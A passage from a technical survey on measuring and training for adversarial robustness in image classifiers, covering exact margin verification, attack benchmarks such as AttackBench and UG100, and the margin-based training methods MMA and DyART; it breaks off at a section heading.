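The lower bound of 0.33 comes from setting a to 1/3, which permits y = 1 at t = 1/3, although the real ReLU outputs zero there. Splitting removes this false solution. A gradient attack starting at t = 0 would fail on the same network because the ReLU is off there and the gradient is zero. It would need to start above t = 0.4. The solver doesn't depend on gradients, but with n undecided units it may have to examine up to 2ⁿ combinations.

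Reluplex, a solver by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method for linear programs. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, solves the linear part of the problem, and then repairs the pairs that break the ReLU rule. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only if repairs keep failing. Reluplex gives a yes-or-no answer to whether any misclassified input lies within distance δ of the original input.

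*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) uses binary search with Reluplex to find the distance to the nearest misclassified input. The lower bound starts at zero and the upper bound at the distance an attack found. Each step tests a distance between them. If Reluplex finds a misclassified input within that distance, the upper bound falls; if it proves that none exists, the lower bound rises. The search stops when the bounds are less than 0.001 apart. In the ℓ∞ norm, the average starting distance was 0.063, which takes about six calls to Reluplex. In the ℓ1 norm it was 7.55, which takes about 13. Each ℓ1 call is also slower, because measuring the distance adds one ReLU for each of an image's 784 pixels.

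### The Carlini–Wagner attack against proven minima

Carlini and colleagues used this method to test the Carlini–Wagner attack. The attack minimises the perturbation size plus a weighted penalty for the score gap, and it repeats the whole optimisation with several weights to find a suitable one.

The test network classified MNIST digits with 97% accuracy. It had about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden units, because the solvers of the time could handle only a few hundred units. A second copy was adversarially trained. For each of ten test images, the attack and Reluplex searched for the closest input that the network assigned to each of the nine wrong classes, giving 90 problems per network and norm. The table covers the problems that Reluplex solved before running out of time.

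| Network and norm | Solved | Average distance, attack | Average distance, proven | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Six solved problems are too few to support the 34.9% figure, but the other rows suggest typical errors of 6% to 12%. Individual errors were often much larger, with proven distances 30% or 40% below the attack's. These large errors tended to occur on the same images. For a digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the proven minima were 21% to 47% below the attack's distances, depending on the target class.

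In the worst cases, the gradient at first led away from the nearest point, and the attack settled in a local minimum. Gradient descent found the proven nearest point after a small step towards it, but random steps didn't help much. Random restarts may therefore fail to correct an attack's largest errors, although they helped FAB a lot on one MNIST network.

The attack may have made further errors on the unsolved problems. On the ordinary network, its average ℓ∞ distance was 0.042 for solved problems and 0.063 for all 90, which implies about 0.078 for the unsolved ones. The problems Reluplex solved were mostly those where the boundary was close. Each distance is to one chosen wrong class, while an image's decision margin is the smallest of its distances to the nine wrong classes. An attack can therefore be inaccurate for distant classes and still estimate the margin well.

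Reluplex solved 35 of the ℓ∞ problems on both networks, which allows a comparison of exact distances with and without adversarial training. The average distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, but in seven cases it fell, by 12.8% on average. These proven distances confirm that adversarial training can bring the boundary closer to some inputs while moving it away from most. The average distance found by the attack rose by nearly the same factor, 4.3, from 0.042 to 0.18, because the attack's errors were similar on both networks and largely cancelled out.

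### UG100: thousands of exact distances

Marro and Lombardi repeated the comparison on a much larger scale and published the results as a dataset called UG100. They used about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained three network designs in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with changes that make ReLU networks easier to verify. The resulting nine networks per dataset had between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. They computed the exact ℓ∞ margins with MIPVerify, a mixed-integer solver.

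For each image, Marro and Lombardi estimated the distance as the smallest found by any of seven methods. These were PGD, the closely related basic iterative method, DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack, a single gradient step, random noise, and the Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified point and follows the boundary towards the original input. FAB was not among them.

The estimates were on average 4.09% too large on MNIST and 2.21% too large on CIFAR-10. With faster settings, the errors were 4.65% and 2.04%, so more computation brought little or no improvement. These errors are smaller than in the earlier study, probably in part because several attacks can compensate for each other's failures and because UG100 measures the distance to any wrong class.

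A straight line fitted to the estimated and exact distances also explained more than 99% of the variation on average. Marro and Lombardi point out that an attack whose estimates are always 10% too high would be as useful as an exact one for many purposes, because dividing by 1.1 corrects them. But when margins vary widely between images, the fit can be close despite sizeable errors on a few of them. A close fit also doesn't show whether the attacks found the nearest boundary point.

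The strong attacks, the solver and the test runs together took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster, or a little more than one core-hour per margin across 18 networks and about 2,300 images per network. The faster attacks took about eight hours in total on a desktop computer with a modest graphics card, or about 0.7 seconds per margin. Despite the long computation on the cluster, MIPVerify failed to prove the minimum for an average of 12% of the MNIST cases and 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases, which the error figures exclude.

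### What small networks can and cannot show

Exact checks on small networks can expose a bad attack, or a training method that makes attacks fail without making the network more robust. If adversarial training had increased the distances found by the attack but not the proven minimum distances, Reluplex would have revealed it. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence that fails on large problems will probably also fail on small ones, where a solver can detect the failure.

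An average error of 2% to 5% on small networks is a poor guide to the error on any particular large one. UG100's CIFAR-10 networks classified between 32% and 56% of unaltered images correctly, while the robust models on RobustBench average about 87%. Larger networks have more linear regions, and so more places where an attack can get stuck. FAB's uneven gains from restarts suggest that the error can also vary a lot between networks. Neither study tested FAB, so its error relative to proven minima remains an open question.

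### A theoretical limit on the error

Theory can bound an estimate's error without a solver, but only near the boundary. In *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Brau, Rossolini and colleagues study a simple estimate in the ℓ2 norm. It starts at the input, computes the gradient once, and follows the real network along that straight line until two classes tie. The first-order estimate uses the same direction but extrapolates from the slope and can miss the boundary. The line search ends on the boundary, so its length t is never less than the true margin d. For inputs close enough to the boundary, Brau and colleagues proved that it can't be much greater either:

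t/ρ < d ≤ t, where ρ is a number above √2 and at most 2.

For example, if t = 0.5 and ρ = 1.5, the margin is between 0.33 and 0.5. When there are several wrong classes, one version of the method searches along a separate line for each class and keeps the shortest distance. Another version reduces computation by searching along only one line.

How close is close enough depends on how quickly the gradient changes. From their formulas, the bound with ρ ≈ 1.46 holds at least up to a distance of

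0.135 × (smallest gradient norm near the boundary) / (largest norm of the second derivatives there).

For a linear classifier, the second derivatives are zero and the range is unlimited. The curved classifier from the FAB example, x₁ + x₂² − 1, has a smallest gradient norm of 1 and a second derivative of 2, so the guaranteed range is only about 0.067. (The theorem also requires a boundary of finite extent, which this example lacks.) The original input is 0.866 from the boundary, and the line search gives 1, an error of only 15%. The estimate can therefore be good well outside the guaranteed range.

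Finding the smallest gradient and the largest second derivative of a real network is very hard, so Brau and colleagues estimate the range from experiments. Any guarantee based on that range is only as reliable as the estimate. Their proof also assumes a smooth function, but a ReLU network has kinks, so they treat it as an approximation of a smooth function.

### Rival attacks on large networks

Most alternatives to FAB follow the gradient of a loss rather than projecting onto a linearised boundary. Decoupling direction and norm (DDN), an ℓ2 attack, takes a gradient step and then projects the point onto a sphere around the original input. It shrinks the sphere if the model misclassifies the point and enlarges it otherwise. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) extends this idea to other norms.

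ALMA, the augmented Lagrangian method for adversarial attack, uses a penalty like Carlini and Wagner's but adjusts its weight during a single run, which avoids many repeated runs. PDGD and PDPGD, two primal-dual methods, also update the perturbation and the weight together.

A fixed-budget attack can also estimate the margin by searching over budgets. The search doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one budget that works and one that doesn't, then narrows the gap between them.

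*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks under equal conditions. The tests used five CIFAR-10 networks with the full test set and four ImageNet networks with 5,000 images. Each attack could make at most 2,000 queries per image, with each forward or backward pass counting as one query. Fixed-budget attacks had to divide these queries among ten search steps.

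### AttackBench's optimality score

Exact margins are out of reach for these networks, so AttackBench uses the smallest distance that any of its attacks found for each image. These distances give a reference curve of robust accuracy against the budget ε. Let ε₀ be the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero, and let B be the accuracy without an attack multiplied by ε₀. An attack's score is

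(B − area under the attack's curve) / (B − area under the reference curve),

with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 100%, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores zero.

In the earlier example, one of the five images is already misclassified, so its distance is 0, and the others have distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05. The accuracy without an attack is 0.8 and ε₀ is 0.05, so B is 0.04. The area under the reference curve is the average of the five distances, 0.024. If an attack finds 0.05 instead of 0.04 for one image and is right about the rest, its area is 0.026 and its score is 0.014/0.016, or 87.5%. Its distances are only 6% too large on average over the four correctly classified images, so a score of 97% doesn't mean that distances are 3% too large.

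FAB's results depend heavily on the network. The table uses the implementation in AdvLib, one of the libraries that Cinà and colleagues tested. It shows one CIFAR-10 network separately because that network's design obscures gradients. The ranks are based on each attack's best implementation, with scores averaged over the other four networks.

| Norm | FAB on four networks | FAB on the network with obscured gradients | FAB's average over all five | Best average of any attack | FAB's rank on the four |
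|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 96.6–98.4% | 0.6% | 78.3% | 97.6% (targeted APGD) | 3rd |
| ℓ2 | 86.1–97.4% | 1.2% | 75.4% | 92.9% (DDN) | 2nd |
| ℓ1 | 74–90% | 2% | 67.4% | 93.2% (PDPGD) | joint 4th |

FAB ranks outside the overall top five in every norm, mainly because of one network. That network keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its output can jump as the input changes. In the ℓ∞ norm, FAB found misclassified inputs for 99.9% of the images, but they were so far from the originals that it scored almost nothing. DeepFool did about as badly, while APGD scored 95.8%. DeepFool and FAB both use the local slope to calculate how far to move, which is a likely reason they failed on this network.

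FAB is also at a disadvantage because it uses many queries per iteration. On the four other networks it used about 360 forward and 1,620 backward passes per image, close to the full budget. These counts are consistent with about 180 iterations, each using two forward passes and one backward pass for each of the nine wrong classes. An attack that needs one forward and one backward pass per iteration gets 1,000 iterations from the same budget. The targeted version of FAB would get more than 600, but AttackBench ran only the untargeted one.

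The choice of software can matter as much as the choice of attack. In the ℓ1 norm on CIFAR-10, APGD averaged 90.9% in its original version but about 26% in another library. That library defaults to five random starts, which used up the queries before the search could reach smaller budgets. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, FAB scored 83% in one library and 61% in another. A training method's description should therefore specify the implementation and settings of its attack, because the attack's name alone gives little indication of how accurate its margins are.

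### Lower costs at a single budget

Testing only whether an attack succeeds at one perturbation budget may take much less computation. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a fixed-budget attack that uses about 3% of AutoAttack's computing time. The "margin" in its name is the gap between the scores of the true class and a chosen wrong class, which the attack minimises instead of the size of the perturbation.

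The attack targets the three wrong classes with the highest scores at the original input, one after another, and stops at the first success. On CIFAR-100, targeting three classes retained 99.5% of the reliability of targeting all 99 wrong classes and took 3.1% of the time.

On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Gao and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 51.14% under 20-step PGD, 47.28% under FAB, 46.69% under their own attack and 46.43% under AutoAttack with untargeted attacks. Their attack takes little compute and came within 0.3 points of AutoAttack, but it doesn't measure distance. Estimating the margin with it would require repeating it at several perturbation budgets.

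### The 2026 attack ensembles

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues combined several minimum-norm attacks to get closer to the best known distances with a fixed amount of computation. Their pool contains ALMA, DDN, FMN, PDGD, PDPGD, σ-zero (which minimises the number of changed values) and a new minimum-norm version of APGD, but not FAB. The new APGD version sets its initial perturbation budget from a first-order estimate of the margin, then shrinks it after a success and expands it after a failure.

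Each attack could run for up to 1,000 queries per image, and most could also restart from five random points. All of them could also target each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. Running every combination would take many queries, so a greedy algorithm built sets that needed fewer. It repeatedly added the run, or the extension of a run, that improved the average optimality score most per query. The algorithm used 17 networks to choose the sets, which were limited to totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Scionis and colleagues then tested the sets on 13 other networks, with 1,000 images for each.

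The score is the one AttackBench uses, except that the reference is the smallest distance that any attack in the new pool found. The table gives averages over the 13 test networks.

| Norm | 4,000 queries | 12,000 queries | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.83% | 98.94% | 97.83% |
| ℓ2 | 98.83% | 99.56% | 97.14% |
| ℓ∞ | 99.29% | 99.57% | 99.23% |

Tripling the queries closed about half of the remaining gap in the ℓ1 norm, more than half in the ℓ2 norm and about 40% in the ℓ∞ norm. AutoAttack reports success or failure at one perturbation budget, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and connected the results to draw its curve. AutoAttack used up to about 7,000 queries per image at a single budget on the test networks. An ensemble with 12,000 queries therefore uses more queries than one AutoAttack run on a robust network but far fewer than ten runs.

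At the single budgets that AutoAttack normally uses, the comparison is closer. With 12,000 queries, the ensembles found robust accuracy at least as low as AutoAttack's on all 13 networks in the ℓ2 norm and on ten in the ℓ1 norm. In the ℓ∞ norm they did so on only five, and AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. On one ImageNet network, robust accuracy was 32.2% under AutoAttack and 33.1% under the ensemble. So AutoAttack must have found perturbations within the budget for at least nine of the 1,000 images where the ensemble found none, which means the ensemble's distances for those images can't be minimal.

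"Optimal" in both benchmarks means the best result from any attack in the pool. If every attack overestimates an image's margin by at least 20%, the one with the smallest estimate still gets a perfect score for that image. Such shared errors are plausible, since the proven minima on MNIST showed that a gradient attack can start in the wrong direction for most target classes of the same image. The 2026 pool consists entirely of gradient attacks, and Scionis and colleagues warn that the pool can't fairly test defences that obscure their gradients.

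The same limitation affects comparisons between defences. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, because more queries can only lower the new curve. But a stronger attack might also lower the established defence's curve, so the rule is more reliable when the gap is large.

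## What theory says a training step needs from a margin estimate

On small networks, a good set of attacks overestimates the average margin by only a few percent. But a training step also needs the margin gradient, the rate at which the margin changes with each parameter, and an attack that estimates the margin closely can still get this gradient badly wrong.

### The margin gradient

Let x̂ be the boundary point nearest to the input x, where the logit margin φ is zero. Suppose a small change to the parameters raises φ at x̂ by 0.01. The model now classifies x̂ correctly, so the boundary has moved away from x. To find out how far, continue along the line from x through x̂ until φ is zero again. At the nearest boundary point, this line points in the direction in which φ falls fastest, and φ falls along it at a rate equal to the dual norm of its input gradient. If that rate is 2, the boundary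 has moved by 0.01/2 = 0.005. The margin gradient is therefore

∇θ d(x) = ∇θ φ(x̂) / ‖∇ₓ φ(x̂)‖_q.

The numerator is the gradient of φ with respect to the parameters θ, and the denominator is the dual norm of the gradient of φ with respect to the input.

Xu and colleagues prove the formula by following x̂ as the parameters change. Since x̂ stays on the boundary, φ(x̂) stays at zero, so the effects of the changing parameters and the moving point must cancel out. Since x̂ is the nearest boundary point, the input gradient of φ points in the opposite direction to the gradient of the distance. The gradient of a norm has a dual norm of 1, so the input gradient of φ equals −‖∇ₓφ(x̂)‖_q times the gradient of the distance. Combining the two conditions gives the formula.

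The formula evaluates both gradients at the boundary point, not at the original input, which removes the false reward for larger scores in the 2018 method by Elsayed and colleagues. Multiplying every score by a common factor leaves φ(x̂) at zero, so the formula correctly gives a rate of zero for that change. In the linear example from the first section, Elsayed's method would give a rate of 1.

### The curved boundary again

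The curved classifier used earlier to illustrate FAB shows how much finding the right boundary point matters. We write the wrong class's lead as g = x₁ + ax₂² − b, where b shifts the boundary and a controls its curvature, and set both to 1. The original input is (0, 0), and φ is −g. FAB's first run found the boundary point (1, 0), but the nearest ones are (0.5, ±0.707).

| | True nearest point (0.5, 0.707) | Point from FAB's first run (1, 0) |
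|---|---|---|
| Distance from (0, 0) | 0.866 | 1 |
| Input gradient of φ | (−1, −1.414) | (−1, 0) |
| ℓ2 norm of that gradient | 1.732 | 1 |
| Derivatives of φ for b and a | 1 and −0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| Derivative of the distance for b | 0.577 | 1 |
| Derivative of the distance for a | −0.289 | 0 |

The exact margin near these parameter values is √(b/a − 1/(4a²)), and differentiating it confirms the values in the middle column. The estimated distance is off by 15%, but its derivative with respect to b is off by 73%, and the estimate misses the effect of a entirely.

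Suppose a training step raises b by 0.1 and a by 0.3. The true margin falls from 0.866 to 0.836, but the distance to the false point grows from 1 to 1.1, so the step looks like an improvement.

The error does less harm if the training step depends on this input alone. The gradient computed from the false point points toward raising b and leaving a unchanged. A small step in that direction still increases the true margin, at 89% of the best possible rate for its length. But a real step must balance many inputs, where the missing derivative for a can matter more.

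### Where the formula breaks down

Before Xu and colleagues, Ding and colleagues derived a version of the margin gradient for their method, max-margin adversarial training (MMA). They assume that the nearest boundary point is unique and that both the norm and the logit margin have continuous second derivatives near it. They also assume that a matrix of these derivatives has full rank, so that the nearest point moves smoothly as the parameters change. ReLU networks have kinks and the ℓ∞ norm has corners, so neither always meets the smoothness conditions. For ReLU networks, Ding and colleagues prove the weaker result that, if the nearest point is unique, reducing the worst loss within the current margin increases the margin.

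Xu and colleagues need only first derivatives and a boundary point that moves smoothly. They treat the ℓ∞ norm separately. If the largest change to any pixel is 0.03, a pixel that has changed by only 0.01 can change further without increasing the norm. At the nearest boundary point, φ must have zero gradient for every such pixel. Otherwise, the attacker could change that pixel further and reach the boundary with a smaller perturbation.

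The curved example breaks the uniqueness condition because it has two nearest points. By symmetry, both points give the same derivatives for a and b, so the formula still works. If we add a term cx₂ to g, with c starting at zero, the derivative for c is −0.408 at the upper point and +0.408 at the lower one. Lowering c moves the boundary away from the input at the upper point but towards it at the lower one. The margin is the smaller of the two distances, so it shrinks whichever way c changes. If an exact search returns only one of these points, changing c according to that point's derivative will reduce the margin.

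Ordinary adversarial training has a similar weakness. Mądry and colleagues justified it with Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the loss gradient at the worst perturbation. The theorem requires the true worst perturbation, but PGD finds only an approximate one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that an inexact solution can give a useless direction, or even a gradient of zero that stops training. If several perturbations are equally bad, even an exact solution may not be enough. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that a step based on just one of them can increase the worst-case loss, and describes Danskin's Descent Direction, a 2023 method that combines the gradients of several.

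These failures are not inevitable. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to PGD training, yet PGD training produces robust networks in practice. A method that maximises margins may also tolerate inexact boundary points, so only experiments can show how accurate those points need to be.

The margin formula also ignores the limits on pixel values. In the linear example, the ℓ1 margin at (1, 1) rises from 1.25 to 1.33 when inputs must stay between 0 and 1. If a parameter adds a constant to φ, the formula gives 1/4 as the margin's rate of change with respect to that parameter, but the true rate is 1/3. This is because the second input is already at its lower limit at the nearest boundary point, so only the first can move further.

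### MMA: matching the budget to the margin

MMA uses the margin gradient indirectly. For each correctly classified image whose margin is below a threshold, it finds an approximate nearest boundary point and trains the network to classify that point correctly. It trains on misclassified images without perturbing them.

To find the boundary point on CIFAR-10, MMA runs ten steps of PGD with a budget equal to the image's estimated margin from the previous epoch. It then uses ten bisection steps to find where the line from the image through the PGD result crosses the boundary. The bisection corrects the distance along that line but not the line's direction. In the curved example, a search along the horizontal axis would still end at (1, 0).

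Ding and colleagues' formula uses a coefficient where Xu and colleagues divide by the dual norm. The printed formula omits a minus sign that their proof requires. Taken literally, it would mean that lowering the loss at the boundary point shrinks the margin. When the norm is smooth, the coefficient has the same magnitude as Xu and colleagues' factor. But MMA's training step treats the coefficient as a constant, which keeps the direction correct for each image but changes the images' relative weights. Suppose φ has an input gradient of norm 1 at one image's boundary point and norm 4 at another's. The same change in φ moves the first boundary four times as far, but MMA gives both images the same weight.

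Training on boundary points can also make the next estimates worse. When Ding and colleagues used only this loss on correctly classified images, the loss became very flat around the inputs, and PGD had more trouble finding successful perturbations. Perturbations made for other networks lowered one model's measured robust accuracy by a further 7.4 points at 8/255. After they added a loss on the unaltered images, which makes the loss surface steeper, the further drop shrank to 3.0 points.

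MMA's case for a separate budget for each image rests on the theorem from the first section, which covers adversarial training with the logit margin as its loss. Consider a single input t that starts at 0, with g(t) = t − 1 as the wrong class's lead, so the margin is 1. Suppose that a training step lowers the largest value of g within the budget. The effect on the margin depends on the budget:

- With a budget of 1, the largest lead is zero, at the boundary itself. Lowering it pushes the boundary further out, so the margin must grow.
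- With a budget of 0.5, the largest lead is −0.5. After the step, the model still classifies every input within 0.5 correctly, so the margin stays above 0.5. It could still fall from 1 to 0.8.
- With a budget of 2, the largest lead is 1. A step that changes g to 8(t − 0.9)/11 lowers this lead to 0.8, but the margin falls from 1 to 0.9.

In each case, the distance at which the lead reaches its old maximum can't shrink. That distance is the margin when the training budget equals the margin, a lower bound on the margin when the budget is smaller, and an upper bound when it is larger. Training with a small budget therefore protects a minimum margin but doesn't necessarily enlarge the margin, while training with a large budget may shrink the margin to reduce errors further away.

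The theorem assumes that the step lowers the true worst-case loss for a given image. A real step uses an approximate attack and reduces the average loss over a batch, so it may raise the loss for some images. Matching each image's budget to its margin doesn't remove this conflict between images.

The theorem suggests starting with a small budget and increasing it as the margins grow. Ding and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a final ℓ∞ budget of 24/255. With the full budget from the start, the network reached 10.9% accuracy on unaltered images, about the same as guessing among ten classes. When they raised the budget gradually over the first 50 epochs, it reached 58.4% on unaltered images and 41.1% under attack at 8/255. The schedule was the same for every image and used no margin estimates.

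They also tracked the ℓ2 margins of 500 training images, estimating them with 1,000 steps of the DDN attack. At the end of training, 37.8% of the margins were below 0.05 under ordinary adversarial training with a budget of 2.5, compared with 20.4% under MMA with a threshold of 3. The two networks misclassified 34.8% and 18.8% of a sample of unaltered test images, respectively, so many of these small margins probably belong to images that the networks got wrong. A budget of 2.5 is also five times the usual ℓ2 limit, which makes the fixed-budget network a weak baseline.

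### DyART: the speed of the boundary

Xu and colleagues' DyART first measures how fast a training step moves the decision boundary relative to each image. This speed is the margin gradient multiplied by the direction in which the parameters are moving, and a positive speed means the margin is growing. Because the step combines the losses of a whole batch, the boundary can move towards an image that the network is training on.

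They observed this for about 29% of the vulnerable images in two CIFAR-10 networks, as the first section described. They calculated the speeds with 100 iterations of FAB and kept only boundary points that passed a check for local optimality. About 85% of correctly classified images had such a point, so the figures leave out the images on which FAB did worst. They also replaced batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using the current batch, because it gives a network different decision boundaries in training and testing.

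A single DyART step on the same batch reduced the conflict. Among images with margins below 4/255 in the network with no prior robustness, 29.2% lost margin under adversarial training, compared with 15.3% under DyART. Xu and colleagues then measured this share throughout training and found that it was consistently lower under DyART, though it never reached zero under either method.

To favour vulnerable images, DyART gives an image with margin R the cost

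h(R) = exp(−αR)/α if R is below a threshold r₀, and zero otherwise.

The margin loss falls at a rate of exp(−αR) as the margin R grows, so a larger α puts more emphasis on small margins. In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, Xu and colleagues set α to 3 and the threshold r₀ to 16/255, or about 0.063. The rate then falls only from 1 at a margin of zero to 0.83 at the threshold. The exponential therefore gives small margins little extra priority, and a variant with α = 0, which has a constant rate, performed about equally well at 8/255. With α = 0, DyART rewards margin growth equally up to a threshold and not at all beyond it, as does the objective from which Ding and colleagues derived MMA.

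### The soft margin and the training algorithm

Plain FAB would make DyART too slow, because it needs a backward pass for every class at every iteration. DyART replaces the highest wrong score with a smooth maximum:

Φ(x) = z_y − (1/β) log Σ exp(βz_j),

where z_y is the true class's score and the sum runs over the wrong classes j. The soft boundary is where Φ is zero, and the soft margin is the distance to it. FAB can then linearise a single boundary, with one backward pass per iteration regardless of the number of classes.

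The smooth maximum is never below the actual maximum, so the soft boundary never lies beyond the true boundary. On the soft boundary, the true class's score exceeds the highest wrong-class score by at most log(K − 1)/β, where K is the number of classes. This limit is about 0.44 for ten classes and DyART's β of 5. The gap is largest when all the wrong classes have the same score and almost vanishes when one of them scores far above the rest. MMA uses the same smoothing with β = 1, which allows a gap of up to 2.2 for ten classes.

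Smoothing brings back some of the false reward for larger scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten has the same effect on the soft boundary as multiplying β by ten, so the soft margin can grow while the true margin stays the same. This reward is limited because the soft margin can never exceed the true one, and a larger β reduces the reward further.

DyART first trains the network for ten epochs on unaltered images, since only correctly classified images have margins. Each later step then works as follows:

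1. Select the images in the batch for which Φ is positive.
2. Run 20 iterations of the adapted FAB on each to find a soft boundary point.
3. Discard points that fail the optimality check.
4. Calculate the margin gradient at the remaining points and weight it by the cost function.
5. Update the parameters using this gradient and the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the whole batch.

On one graphics card, a step with a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images took 46 milliseconds for ordinary training, 531 for adversarial training with ten PGD steps, and 1,171 for DyART with 20 search iterations. DyART took 743 milliseconds with ten search iterations.

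MMA and DyART differ in several ways at once:

| | MMA | DyART |
|---|---|---|
| Search on CIFAR-10 | Ten PGD steps, then bisection | 20 steps of the adapted FAB |
| Smoothing (β) | 1 | 5 |
| Division by the input gradient's dual norm | No | Yes |
| Priority for smaller margins | None below the threshold | Slight at α = 3 |
| ℓ∞ threshold on CIFAR-10 | 12/255, 20/255 or 32/255 | 16/255 in the main experiments |

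### How good the boundary points have to be

The margin-gradient formula also holds at a locally nearest boundary point, and Xu and colleagues argue that the boundary's speed there is still informative, especially if the point is close to the input. But pushing one part of the boundary away increases the margin only until another part becomes the nearest. Suppose an input has boundary points at distances of 1.00 and 1.02, and a training step moves the first to 1.05 without moving the second. The margin grows by only 0.02, and the next step has to use the gradient at the second point.

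The gradient can also become extremely large just before part of the boundary disappears. Suppose an input at 0 has a small pocket of misclassified inputs around 1, with φ(t) = (t − 1)² − c. The near edge of the pocket is at 1 − √c, so the derivative of the margin with respect to c is −1/(2√c), which has magnitude 5 when c is 0.01 and 50 when c is 0.0001. When c reaches zero, the pocket vanishes and the margin jumps to the next part of the boundary. Small pockets can therefore dominate a training step even though a very small change in φ would remove them.

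Xu and colleagues' optimality check can't guarantee that a boundary point is even locally the nearest to the input. In the ℓ2 norm, it tests whether the line from the boundary point back to the input is nearly parallel to the gradient of φ, with a cosine above 0.8. The false point (1, 0) in the curved example has a cosine of 1, but moving along the boundary from it in either direction reduces the distance to the input. The check uses only first derivatives, which can't distinguish a minimum from other stationary points of the distance along the boundary.

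In the ℓ∞ norm, which DyART uses, the full check that a boundary point is nearest has three parts: φ must be close to zero, the pixels with the largest changes must have moved in the right direction, and the gradient must be close to zero for most of the other pixels. With 20 iterations, the search rarely finds points that meet the third condition, so DyART drops it during training. About 95% of the soft boundary points meet the other two. DyART therefore uses a correct formula for the margin gradient, but mostly applies it at points that fail the third condition.

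### Exact margins on separable data

Linear classifiers allow a test of the theory without search error. Suppose a linear classifier can separate the two classes in the training data. It predicts the sign of the inner product of its weights w and the input. An input's ℓ2 margin is its distance to the flat decision boundary, and the worst perturbation moves the input straight towards that boundary. The max-margin classifier has the largest distance γ between its boundary and the nearest training example.

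Ordinary gradient descent on a suitable loss eventually finds this classifier, but it can be extremely slow. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) illustrates why with a single training example at (1, 0). The largest possible margin is 1, and the best weights point along the first axis. If training starts with weights of (0, 10), the example's gradient never changes the second weight, so the first has to grow large relative to it. With the logistic loss and a step size of 1, reaching a margin of 0.9 takes about 900 million steps.

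Adversarial training with a budget of 0.9 reaches that margin in 13 steps. The attack shifts the example against the current weights, initially to (1, −0.9), and training on the shifted example also reduces the second weight. Charles and colleagues prove more generally that, for any budget below γ, adversarial training by gradient descent reaches a margin at least as large as the budget in a number of steps that grows only polynomially as the budget approaches γ. In their experiments on synthetic data and on the Iris dataset of flower measurements, the margin rose quickly to the budget and then much more slowly.

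Exact attacks alone do not guarantee that training quickly reaches a large margin. Charles and colleagues also analyse a procedure that collects every adversarial example so far and picks any classifier that gets all of them right. In the worst case, the classifier's margin can stay small for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, because nothing in the procedure favours a large margin. How a training step uses a boundary point can therefore matter as much as how accurately the attack found it.

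Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, show that adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget below the margin γ converges to the max-margin classifier. If the budget is close enough to γ, the error in the classifier's direction shrinks roughly as 1/√T after T steps, compared with 1/log T for ordinary training. Ignoring constants, these are about 0.001 and 0.07 after a million steps. The faster rate depends on knowing γ precisely, because the gap between the budget and γ must shrink as the planned number of steps increases.

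If the budget overestimates γ, no linear classifier can get every perturbed example right. Li and colleagues prove that adversarial training is then equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on large weights, which may not produce the largest margin. When attacks misestimate γ, they overestimate it, because the distances they find are upper bounds. For other norms, if the budget is below γ, the classifier's margin is at least the budget and approaches the largest possible margin as the budget approaches γ, but the convergence rate they prove is only logarithmic.

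These results concern one limit for the whole dataset, set by the hardest training example. MMA and DyART instead sum terms for individual images, so larger margins on some images can offset a smaller margin on another. Deep networks also lack the closed-form attack that makes the linear results possible.

### From training margins to test images

Even a perfect margin gradient enlarges margins only on the training images. For linear models, theorems connect large training margins to low error on new data. But a deep network can bend its boundary around individual training images, which enlarges their margins without enlarging those of similar test images. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) describes robust overfitting, a common pattern in adversarial training in which robust test error rises late in training while robust training error continues to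 fall.

DyART also shows this pattern. Xu and colleagues found that, over a whole training run, the share of vulnerable training images losing margin declined under both DyART and adversarial training. Under both methods, robust accuracy also became increasingly higher on the training set than on the test set. To limit this problem in their main experiments, they stopped training early, based on robust accuracy on 1,024 held-out images.

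## An experiment that swaps the margin estimator inside one training method

MMA and DyART differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show what a better margin estimate contributes. A more direct test keeps one training method and changes its margin estimator. Brooks and colleagues attempted this in August 2025. They started from a simple loss that uses the first-order estimate, added parts of DyART to it, and measured the robustness of the resulting networks. They concluded that accurate margin gradients helped but more accurate margins did not. However, every variant except DyART itself had almost no robustness under AutoAttack, so the results support a narrower conclusion.

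### The large-margin loss

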